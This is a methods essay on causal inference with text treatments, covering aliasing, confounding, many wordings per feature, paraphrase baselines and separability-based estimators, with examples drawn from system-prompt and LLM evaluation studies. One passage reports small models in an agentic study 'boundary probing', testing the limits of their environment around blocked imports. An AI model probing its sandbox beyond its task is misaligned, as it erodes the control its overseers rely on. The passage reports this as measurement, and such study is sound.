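In the reasons example, one prompt in five breaks the pattern because it is long without reasons or short with them. These exceptions let anyone who has recorded length estimate the effects of the two features separately. If every prompt fit the pattern, half would be short without reasons and half would be long with them. The raw comparison would then be 18 − 30 = −12 points, and no calculation could divide the 12 points between reasons and length.

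This is aliasing, in which another feature changes every time the feature studied does. Under aliasing, neither independence nor overlap holds. Measuring the other feature doesn't help, because there is no long prompt without reasons to compare with. A test of only two texts always has this problem. In the airline's original prompts A and B, for example, reasons, politeness and length were aliases of one another.

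Fong and Grimmer looked for the problem in 51 articles with text-based treatments that two leading political science journals published between 2015 and 2019. All but one aimed to estimate the effect of a latent treatment.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Possible aliasing | One text per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% |
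| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% |

These percentages correspond to 29 articles with possible aliasing and 47 with a single text per condition. One experiment tested whether appeals to ethnic or community identity persuade people to vote. Its control text encouraged people to recycle. The treatment text therefore differed from the control in its appeal to identity, but also in telling people to vote and reminding them when the election was.

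The five conjoint experiments had no aliasing because they varied several attributes independently. But like most of the other studies, they used only one wording for each attribute. Even without aliasing, extending a result from one text to others requires assuming that the feature does not interact with anything unmeasured.

Collections of real system prompts contain strong associations of this kind. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 prompts from 62 companies. They judged 152 of the 155 chat-assistant prompts to have a cautious or truth-seeking stance, and none of the 108 coding-agent prompts. Comparing cautious prompts with purely operational ones in this collection would therefore mostly mean comparing chatbots with programming tools. Prompt length is also associated with content. The prompts that Anthropic publishes for five Claude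 models average 3,080 words, and about a third of that text is safety policy. The leaked prompts for the same models average 20,215 words, with 9% safety policy and far more instructions about tools. Most of the collection is unverified leaks, and the classifier behind the percentages made errors in about a quarter of the cases checked, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are too large for that to matter much here.

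Aliasing can occur within a single sentence. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the plain instruction with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell by 21.1 points. They conclude that negative wording alone cannot explain the drop. Compliance also fell by 18.2 points for a positive sentence that mentioned the number later, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". In a related test with eleven models, a different sentence beginning with "avoid" lowered compliance by only 2.6 points. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences differ in vocabulary, structure and other respects at once, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributes.

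### Comparing whole constitutions and whole prompts

Studies that compare complete documents face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten open models answered medical ethics questions under four conditions. Its "constitutions" were ethical policies placed in the system prompt, so no training was involved. The conditions were no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles for physicians, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short "Mitigation" prompt about avoiding harm. The nine other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three each for the principles of autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.

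On 400 clinical dilemmas, the WHO text produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models. It raised the average justice score across all ten from 1.36 to 1.53, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25.

Yang and colleagues kept the questions and the models' settings the same across conditions, and write that any difference in behavior is therefore "attributable to the constitution". This is right for the constitutions as complete texts. The study contains more than 3.4 million individual scores, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the larger differences.

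Identifying which feature of the WHO text was responsible is much harder. Yang and colleagues describe the text as a governance framework that stresses autonomy and equitable access, and the autonomy and justice scores changed most. Emphasizing these values may have made the models act on them, but the three constitutions also differ in source, purpose and wording. The scoring may also matter, because one of the justice criteria is whether the answer attends to vulnerable groups and accessibility. A model could gain points by repeating the topics of the WHO text without reasoning any better about the case.

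The results for Llama-3-8B are a further reason for doubt. With the WHO text, its scores on all four principles fell, and its score for doing good went from 1.78 to 1.37. On a second set of questions, the same text made almost no difference to this model. An explanation based on the values in the text would have to account for both results. A more mundane explanation, such as the model's difficulty with a particular combination of instructions and scenario, could fit equally well.

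Even the shortest of the constitutions bundles several features. Yang and colleagues cite Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* as the source of the Mitigation prompt, which that study describes in three versions of a short safety cue. One stresses institutional policy and documentation, another reducing immediate risk, and the third verifying identity and consent. All three also tell the model about escalating problems to someone else. If such a cue changes a model's answers, caution, paperwork and the option of handing over the decision are all possible causes.

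Yang and colleagues' proposal does not require resolving this. They suggest testing the available constitutions on each model and choosing the best one that doesn't lower any principle's score by more than a small tolerance. Using 30 test questions picks the same constitution as using the full set about 90% of the time. A hospital could use the method without knowing why one works better than another, but it would learn little about how to write a fifth constitution.

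In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another player who has no say. They tested eight models with eight system prompts. Four prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were versions of the prompts for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. To reduce the influence of any one phrasing, they wrote ten versions of the user's request and ran each ten times, for up to 100 replies for each pairing of model and system prompt.

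Most models split the money evenly. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made several of them noticeably more generous, while Claude's had little effect. Einwiller and colleagues infer that "the content and framing" of system prompts can influence behavior. The experiment can't show which content or framing produced the generosity, because the vendors' prompts differ from one another in too many ways. The study tested ten wordings of the user's prompt but only one version of each system prompt, so the features of each system prompt are aliased, meaning that their effects can't be separated.

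The results weigh against the idea that longer and more elaborate prompts always make models more generous, since Claude's prompt was longer and more elaborate but did not have that effect. The report is less clear about individual models, listing Llama both among those that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.

Researchers can separate some features by planning the texts as a set. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) crossed eight families of instruction with three levels of clarity and wrote three versions of each combination, for 72 prompts in all. Every family appears at every level of clarity, so clarity cannot explain an average difference between families, though features that the design doesn't cross with family still can.

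### Dates in the Hong Kong experiment

Fong and Grimmer's own experiment had far more texts. In December 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, they had 1,983 Americans each read a short text made up of several arguments, then rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The latent treatment was whether the text mentioned a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. Six other arguments, about topics like the protesters' bravery or the threat from China, could also appear.

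The commitment argument had 100 versions. They referred to the law by name or as a bill, and dated its passage to 1992, to 27 years ago or to George H. W. Bush's presidency. They also varied in whether the law protected Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy or its right to govern itself. The other arguments varied in similar ways, which made 555,660 texts possible, and a program assembled one at random for each person.

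Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. When Fong and Grimmer repeated the experiment in October 2020 with 2,072 people, the effect was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.2. In the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so the commitment tended to come with longer texts. The second run fixed this by randomizing the number of arguments separately. This change may have contributed to the smaller estimate, but the two results are about 1.2 standard errors apart, so chance could also explain the gap.

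Fong and Grimmer then considered an objection that the original plan had not covered. Many of the texts mentioned dates in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which might remind readers of a time when America was more dominant, or make a commitment seem long-standing or outdated. Texts with such dates were also more likely to mention the commitment, by about 24 percentage points in the first run and 22 in the second. Dates seemed to raise support by 2.3 points in the first run, but this is weak evidence because the standard error was 1.2. The evidence from the second run was weaker still.

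Because some texts with the commitment had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could record the dates and adjust for them after the experiment. The estimated effects of the commitment changed only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. If they had compared just one text that mentioned the commitment with one that didn't, they would have needed a new experiment to answer the objection.

### What is in the text, and what nobody has listed

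Text has an important advantage over most subjects of causal research, because every confounding feature of a text is in the text and can be measured later. In a study of coffee and health, a researcher who realizes too late that sleep might matter can't find out how the participants slept. But if a critic suggests that prompts with reasons also contain more examples, the researcher can go back and count the examples. This works only if the texts vary enough, because counting can't separate the effects of aliases, which are features that always occur together.

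*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) examines experiments in which each prompt describes one condition and leaves many details unspecified. A model may fill in those details with assumptions that can vary with the treatment, and rereading the texts will not reveal them. For example, a system prompt that gives a reason for its weather rule might lead a model to treat the airline as unusually careful, and so to follow the other rules more closely as well. Fong and Grimmer regard such inferences as a separate problem that arises after the text is settled. An airline that only wants fewer broken rules can ignore the distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the reason works by making the rule easier to understand.

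The greater limitation is that researchers have to think of a feature before they can measure it. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that replacing even a single word, such as one that indicates a person's gender, also changes the vocabulary, the grammatical relations and the statistics of the tokens the model receives. Adding or removing an entire explanation changes much more. People who explain their rules may also write more clearly, contradict themselves less often and choose more sensible rules, and some of these qualities are hard to score.

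The fourth assumption cannot hold for every feature that anyone could define, as Fong and Grimmer show with a simple proof. If a researcher relabels 20% of the texts that have the studied feature as lacking it, and 20% of the others as having it, the new labels technically define another feature. This feature is only a noisy copy of the original, but it violates the assumption because it varies with the original and appears to affect the outcome. Fong and Grimmer therefore recommend concentrating on features that are conceptually distinct from the treatment, common in the texts, and plausibly related to the outcome. Rare features and those with weak effects cause little bias.

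The smaller the effect being measured, the weaker a missed feature can be and still distort the estimate. In the reasons example, suppose that giving reasons lowers rule-breaking by 2 points, and that the researcher has accounted for length but overlooked a feature that lowers rule-breaking by 10 points. If that feature is 20 percentage points more common in prompts with reasons, it shifts the estimate by 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, and the effect of reasons appears to be twice its true size. If the feature is 20 percentage points more common in prompts without reasons, the effect seems to vanish.

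## One feature in many wordings

Even after a researcher has dealt with every confounding feature, the feature under study can be worded in many ways. An airline could justify its weather rule by writing that customers might mistake a remark for an official forecast, that a wrong remark could get the company sued, or that the rule is company policy. A codebook function for "gives a reason" returns 1 for all three prompts. If the model responds differently to each, it is unclear which number "the effect of giving a reason" refers to.

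### An objection from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long argued over a similar problem. Miguel Hernán holds that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question, although people often assume it is. Someone can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, and these will not have the same effect on lifespan.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, put the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Their main example is surgery, where each surgeon delivers a different version of the treatment. Let Yⱼ(a, k) be the outcome for patient *j* under treatment *a* in version *k*. The treatment has a single outcome for each patient only if

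Yⱼ(a, k) = Yⱼ(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

This condition is called treatment variation irrelevance. It fails for surgery if some surgeons are better than others, and for prompts if one way of giving a reason works better than another.

*Compared to What?* applies the objection to researchers who edit one detail of a prompt and watch how the answer changes. Replacing "male" with "female" is an exact change of words, but it is only one way to change a patient's gender. A researcher could also swap the pronouns, and the model might react differently. "The effect of the patient's gender" therefore doesn't specify a single alternative prompt.

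Not everyone accepts that such questions are defective. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes a rival school, which holds that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can name an intervention that would reveal them. VanderWeele (2018) takes a position that is easier to apply and attributes the ambiguity to an incomplete description of the hypothetical situation. The effect is well defined once the description covers everything that affects the outcome.

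The exact text of a prompt is a complete description of it, so any comparison of two prompts is well defined, and the airline can run it. The remaining problem is how to combine many such comparisons into one number for the feature.

### An average over which wordings?

One answer is to average over the wordings. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result across surgeons. An airline that tells fifty employees to explain their rules is in a similar position, since it won't control how each one phrases the explanation.

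In the surgery example, the treatment is chosen before the surgeon, whereas a text's exact words are written before the codebook function sorts them. VanderWeele and Hernán also cover this second order, using a loneliness score from 20 to 80 that a researcher has split into "lonely" (above 35) and "not lonely". If nothing confounds the comparison between the two groups, it matches a trial that assigns one group scores drawn at random from those above 35 and the other group scores drawn at random from the rest. Nobody could realistically run that trial, but the equivalent for prompts is easy. A researcher sorts a collection into prompts with and without reasons, then draws at random from each pile. This gives the comparison a definite meaning, although the prompts in the two piles may still differ in length or politeness.

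The drawback is that the average depends on which wordings are in the piles. Suppose the airline knows how each kind of reason affects the rate of rule-breaking (the numbers are invented).

| Reason given | Change in rule-breaking | Share in staff-written prompts | Share in prompts from a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may be misled | −6 points | 60% | 10% |
| The company may be sued | −2 points | 30% | 30% |
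| It is company policy | +1 point | 10% | 60% |
| Average effect | | −4.1 points | −0.6 points |

Both averages are correct. Someone who reports only that "reasons reduce rule-breaking by 4 points" has left out the population of wordings, and a company that uses the template would get a worse result than it expected. VanderWeele and Hernán make the same point about medicine, where the claim that "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the way versions are currently assigned. Some versions of the control could still be better than every version of the treatment.

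They also discuss a study of what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. The study considered two ways to do this. One raised everyone below 30 minutes to exactly 30. The other gave each of them a duration drawn from similar people who already exercised for at least 30 minutes. An airline could likewise add the shortest possible reason to every prompt, or add reasons like those its better prompt writers already give, and the two could have quite different effects.

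### Why more replies do not help

An experiment with one text per condition doesn't average over wordings. Fong and Grimmer call its result a local effect, since it may not carry over to other texts. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because the number of texts stays the same.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use this design in one experiment in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. Models read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. One prompt is neutral, and each of the other three draws attention to a different answer. Kim and colleagues interpret the resulting shifts as effects of semantic "frames". But only one prompt expresses each frame, so the experiment measures only the effects of these four prompts. Another prompt that stressed contradiction might shift the answers much less.

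Consistent replies can make one wording look more reliable than it is. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics and asked for the top 20 genes, ten times per prompt. Each model's lists were almost identical from run to run. Riasat then compared the lists from two prompts with nearly the same meaning, dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. The overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. The prompts differed slightly in whether they stressed statistical significance or the size of the effect, so some of the change may have been a correct response to a different request. Still, no number of repeats of the first prompt would have revealed the change. Claude's perfect score doesn't mean its answers were good, because on a related task it returned 20 gene names per run that were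 not in the table.

The size of the problem follows from a standard formula. Suppose a researcher draws *m* wordings at random from a population and collects *n* replies to each. Let τ² be the variance of the true rates across wordings and σ² the variance of a single reply around its wording's rate. The variance of the overall average is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

The second term shrinks with the total number of replies, *mn*. The first shrinks only with the number of wordings.

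Suppose a behavior occurs in 30% of replies on average, and its rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. Then τ² = 0.08² = 0.0064, and σ² is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is what 1,000 replies buy:

| Wordings | Replies to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 points |

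With one wording and a million replies, the standard error for the feature would still be 8.0 points. The usual formula gives only 1.4 points because it treats the 1,000 replies as independent draws. That figure is right for the one wording tested, but far too small for the feature.

These are standard errors for a single rate. Comparing texts with and without a feature involves two rates, so if each side has its own wordings and its own 1,000 replies, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 11.5 points with one wording per side and 2.7 points with forty.

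Replies are cheap, but writing and checking a new wording takes time. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of replies per wording is

n = √((σ²/τ²) × (cost of a wording / cost of a reply))

If a wording costs as much as 100 replies, this comes to about 57 replies per wording. Collecting a thousand replies to one prompt would be a poor use of money unless only that prompt matters.

The formula also assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the prompts that employees would write. If one language model writes forty paraphrases of one sentence, they may all share that model's style, and the average then describes only that model's paraphrases.

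### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

A researcher who has only one edit to test, and can't collect many versions of it, can use a paraphrase baseline. The researcher measures how much the edit changes the model's answers, then measures how much they change when the original text is reworded but keeps its meaning. If both changes are about the same size, the edit may have mattered only because it altered some words.

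*Compared to What?* begins with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed a small DeepSeek model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% alone isn't good evidence of gender bias. A larger DeepSeek model changed its answer on 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases. This gap was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but at 1.4 percentage points it is much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

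The paraphrase has to alter about as many tokens as the edit does. On one yes-or-no question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each text up to 50 times, until the share of altered tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. For a gender swap that altered a single token, one matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

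They then used MedPerturb, a dataset behind an earlier claim that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions more than doctors' decisions. Two Llama models read 100 patient descriptions and answered three questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Each description also came in four edited versions: gender swapped, gender removed, hesitant phrases added, and colorful language added.

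Counting changed answers is a crude measure, because a model that goes from 95% to 85% sure of "yes" still answers "yes". The researchers also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers before the edit (P) and after it (Q):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here KL(P‖M) is the sum over answers of P × log(P/M). With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 at most. For each patient description *i*, they calculated

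Δᵢ = JSD(original, edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and tested whether the average was above zero. This measure needs the model's token probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic do not release, so tests on Claude have to rely on its replies.

Five measures, four edits, three questions and two models gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

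Fourteen of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant change when the edit was compared with the model's ordinary variation across repeated replies. Twelve of those 14 were not significant on any measure when the edit was compared with paraphrases. The two kinds of test use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. The method also detected gender bias across 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, where changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" by about 0.5. Those log-odds vary between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer. For the larger model,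 gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did.

They found that bias by checking the direction of the change. Most of their other tests measure only its size, which limits what the negative results can show. Suppose that a gender swap changes 15 of 100 decisions, always from "see a doctor" to "stay at home", while a paraphrase also changes 15, about half in each direction. Both change decisions at the same rate, but only the swap shows a bias toward staying at home.

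Another result in the same paper comes from DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of a favorable answer by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic comparisons produced a significantly larger change than paraphrasing. But paraphrases could change answers as much as a consistent racial effect does while raising some and lowering others. The 14 tests therefore don't show that the model treats everyone alike.

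The MedPerturb results have narrower limits. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, so an edit needs a larger effect to stand out from them. But most of the heavily rewritten descriptions had no paraphrase that changed the text as much, and every mismatched paraphrase changed it too little. This makes the colorful-language result a little less certain and the negative results about hesitant language more convincing.

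A developer who deletes a line from a system prompt could use the same baseline. If deleting a 20-word line changes 5% of the replies, the developer can reword about 20 words elsewhere in the prompt and see whether that also changes 5%. The direction of the changes also matters, because a deletion that always makes replies worse is more of a concern than a rewording that makes some worse and others better.

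### Which behaviors survive rewording

Researchers can also use rewording to check a whole study. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables, and vague instructions like "Do what you want." The models could read and write files for up to 50 turns. They read the records in 96.9% of these runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%.

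Kozachek and Srivastava then reworded two of the instructions and reran two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The broad patterns held, and both models still spent most of their turns exploring. Across four rewordings in each of four settings, every file Llama wrote was boilerplate, such as one containing "hello world", and Qwen never wrote boilerplate.

Boundary probing, or testing the limits of the environment, was much less stable across wordings. It mostly consisted of reasoning about blocked software imports. In the main study, models did it 60% less often when there were records to read than in a nearly empty folder (0.34 versus 0.87 turns per run). But rewording the instruction cut one model's rate in the nearly empty folder from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. With the records of one setting present, rewording raised Llama's rate from 0.13 to 0.6–1.0. Kozachek and Srivastava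 therefore limit the 60% figure to the exact instructions they used.

Some apparent effects of wording have another explanation. In one setting, Llama produced something in 53% of runs under "Do what you want." and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava later reran the original instruction, the rate was 100%, so the higher rates can't be attributed to the rewordings. Sampling noise would rarely cause a jump from 53% to 100% in 15 runs, so the way the model was served may have changed in between.

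Llama produced something in 30% to 50% of runs after "No task has been assigned to you." and in 70% to 90% after "There is currently no task for you to complete." This difference is harder to dismiss, because the second sentence gave the higher rate in all four settings, averaging 80% against 42.5% over 40 runs per wording. The 8-point spread between wordings in the earlier example is modest by comparison, at least for a small model given such a vague instruction.

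### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common automatic method, which picks the option the model gives the highest probability. The standard deviation across the twelve versions was 28 points with this method, but 0.5 points when another language model read Gemma-2's answers and judged whether they were correct.

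The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with an average correlation between versions of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On a mathematics benchmark, a careful program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language-model judge's, so a language model is not the only remedy.

This is good evidence that some earlier studies overstated the problem, but it concerns only average accuracy. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answers to all twelve versions were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of a set of very hard science questions. Wording therefore still affected many individual answers, but the changes largely canceled out in the average.

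Such canceling may not occur for behaviors other than getting the right answer. Zhan and colleagues found that rewording an instruction lowered compliance with a word limit by about 20 points. Overly strict answer matching is very unlikely to explain that drop, because compliance can be checked by counting the words.

The wording of a judge's prompt also affects its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts for a judge that chooses the better of two responses. One judge model chose the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and another on 7 of 10, though ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small changes to a judge's prompt can shift its alignment score by 1 to 5 points, while changing the randomness setting moved one judge's score by at most 0.6 points over 3,771 records. The effect of the prompt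 varied with the judge and the model being judged. A researcher should therefore use the same judge prompt in every condition, and repeat the analysis with a second prompt if the effect is only a few points.

The spread between wordings depends on the behavior, the model and the scoring, so it is worth measuring in a pilot. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings with 100 replies each, and the behavior again occurs about 30% of the time. Chance alone would give the ten observed rates a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 9.2 points, subtracting the chance variance leaves a true spread of about 8 points, and the main experiment needs many wordings. If it is close to 4.6 points, the true spread is probably small. With a true spread of half a point, 1,000 replies to one wording would give a standard error of 1.5 points, almost the same as 1,000 replies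 divided among forty wordings.

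## Changing one feature while the rest stay fixed

Testing many wordings doesn't remove confounding, because prompts that give reasons may still be longer than prompts that don't. A researcher can control for length in the analysis, by comparing prompts that differ only in whether they give a reason, or can edit a prompt to add a reason while keeping its length and everything else the same.

Isolating a feature's effect by calculation requires overlap, meaning that texts alike in every other relevant feature occur both with and without that feature. Editing the texts instead requires separability, meaning that someone can change the feature without changing the confounding features. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) describes a method for estimating the effects of text features whose central assumption is separability.

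Their *Supplementary Materials* (2026) illustrate it with two sets of short sentences. In one set, the feature is a male pronoun and the confounding feature is the word "lawyer" or "doctor". Male pronouns appear in two thirds of the sentences with those words and in one third of the others. The features are associated but separable, because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession.

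In the other set, the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounding feature is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to be about Mr. Park also requires changing "her" to "his", so separability fails. The set still contains all four combinations of title and pronoun, including "Mrs. Li met him." Imai and Nakamura prove that separability implies overlap, but this example shows that overlap can hold without separability. Checking only which combinations occur would therefore not reveal that separability fails.

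### Why a better description of the text can make things worse

To compare texts that are alike except for one feature, a researcher needs a description of everything else in them. A common method uses the propensity score, *e*, the probability that a text with that description has the feature. The researcher weights each text with the feature by 1/*e* and each text without it by 1/(1 − *e*), which makes both groups resemble the whole collection.

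In the airline's invented collection, 80% of long prompts and 20% of short ones gave reasons, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. If the shares were 99% and 1%, some prompts would get a weight of 100, and the result would depend on a handful of them. If the shares were 100% and 0%, no comparison would be possible, because there would be no long prompts without reasons and no short prompts with them.

Researchers often describe a text with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent content and style. But a good embedding of a prompt also represents the reason in it. Feldman and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings predicted the feature under study almost perfectly, which pushes every propensity score toward 0 or 1. A cruder description, such as a count of each word, is less likely to push the scores to these extremes but may miss tone or clarity, leaving any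 confounding from those features in the estimate.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, express this trade-off as a limit on the bias from omitted features:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error when predicting the outcome from the feature and the description, and ν is the root-mean-square weight. The researcher has to supply C_Y, which represents how much the omitted features would improve the prediction, and C_D, which represents how much they would change the weights. A richer description usually lowers σ and raises ν.

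*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on political opinions whose effects had already been measured in an experiment. The researchers filtered the texts and altered the outcomes to make respectfulness a confounder, and repeated this 100 times. Weighting by word counts almost always recovered the right answer, while two methods built on a language model failed. One of those two gave at least one text a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1 in every repetition for all six outcomes.

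Tierney and colleagues attribute much of the failure to lost overlap, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the run they report in detail, the method failed on two of the outcomes even though 83% and 85% of its scores for them were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 83% for word counts. They suspect that the method also missed the confounding. Word counts aren't always reliable either, since a different calculation based on them also gave wrong answers.

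### Imai and Nakamura's learned summary

Imai and Nakamura try to keep what matters for the outcome and leave out the feature itself. Their method has six steps.

1. An open model, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, writes the texts or repeats existing ones word for word.
2. The researcher saves the model's internal representation of each text. For Llama, this is 4,096 numbers from the last layer at the final token.
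3. A codebook function marks which texts have the feature, and randomly assigned readers respond to them.
4. A neural network compresses each representation into a summary, *f*, and predicts the response from it, with separate output branches for texts with and without the feature.
5. Another model estimates the propensity score from the summary alone.
6. Double machine learning, a method that corrects one model's predictions with the help of another, combines the two.

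The network has separate branches for inputs with and without the feature, so also storing the feature in the summary has little benefit. Some earlier methods destroyed overlap by training the summary to predict the feature as well as the outcome.

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the predicted outcomes with and without the feature. The estimate is the average over all observations of

μ₁(fᵢ) − μ₀(fᵢ) + Zᵢ(Yᵢ − μ₁(fᵢ))/e(fᵢ) − (1 − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ₀(fᵢ))/(1 − e(fᵢ))

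The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the predicted effect, and the remaining terms correct it using weighted prediction errors. The researcher fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can still be close when each model is moderately wrong.

Besides separability, the method requires random assignment and a model that always writes the same text from the same representation. It also assumes that the confounding features are much simpler than the full text. Tierney and colleagues object that nobody can test such an assumption inside a black-box model, though they were criticizing an earlier version of the paper.

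Imai and Nakamura ran simulations with 4,000 invented biographies of politicians. In the simulations where separability probably held, the feature was a military background and the confounding features were a topic and the text's sentiment. To break separability, they used two topics defined by many of the same words. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points. Coverage is the share of 200 runs in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

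| Separability | Confounding | Bias of raw comparison | Bias of their method | Coverage of their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Weak | 3.6 | −0.3 | 94% |
| Holds | Moderate | 8.0 | −1.1 | 95% |
| Holds | Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 88% |
| Fails | Weak | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0% |
| Fails | Moderate | 4.4 | 6.7 | 0% |
| Fails | Strong | 44.0 | 76.3 | 0% |

With separability, the method removes most of the bias whether confounding is weak, moderate or strong, but under strong confounding the remaining bias is about as large as the effect. Without separability, the method does worse than the unadjusted comparison, and its narrower confidence intervals would make a researcher more confident in the result.

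Real experiments give some further support. Imai and Nakamura reanalyzed Fong and Grimmer's Hong Kong study, which randomized the arguments and so provided a good benchmark. The new method estimated effects of 6.2 and 2.0 points in the study's two runs, compared with benchmarks of 5.2 and 2.7. Two older methods based on BERT, a small language model, estimated 26.6 and 24.4 points in the first run, though both came close to the benchmark in the second. For military background in real politicians' biographies, the new method estimated an effect of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the older ones estimated −4.3 and 45.7. There is no benchmark for that effect, but 45.7 is hard to believe.

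Extreme propensity scores can reveal some failures of separability, and did so in the simulations, but they would not reveal the problem with "Mr." and the pronouns. For such cases, Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a model change only the feature being studied in each text, collecting new responses, and checking that the estimate stays about the same.

### Steering the text and cleaning the controls

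Feldman and colleagues create the variation themselves. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activations into many components, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. As the model writes, they push its activations *a* in the direction *w* of one component:

a′ = a + α‖a‖w

A larger α makes the intervention stronger. They generated 607,500 texts, using 300 starting texts and 25 values of α for each of 81 combinations of model, dataset and component. They then measured how strongly each text expressed the component and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

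This kind of steering often changes more than the intended feature. In one example, the steered component represented insults and the model was replying to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers. At α = 0 the reply supported the ban. At 0.2 it contained no insults but defended the businesses and homeowners who rely on leaf blowers, and at 0.5 it was insulting and barely coherent. The change of position may be due to chance variation between replies, but if insults and disagreement tend to increase together, disagreement is a confounding feature.

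To adjust for such side effects without losing overlap, Feldman and colleagues remove information about the feature from the embedding. One version predicts each number in the embedding from the feature and subtracts the prediction. The other drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most.

They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ under three assumptions. The first is that overlap holds given the cleaned controls. The second is that, among texts with the same controls, the other features differ between the two groups by at most δ on average. The third is that a one-unit difference in those features changes the expected outcome by at most L.

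In simulations with a true effect of 5, controlling for the full embedding gave an average bias of about 4. Subtracting predictions reduced the bias to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model, and dropping the principal component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. For components that responded poorly to steering, subtracting predictions sometimes failed, with an average bias of 379 on texts from one model.

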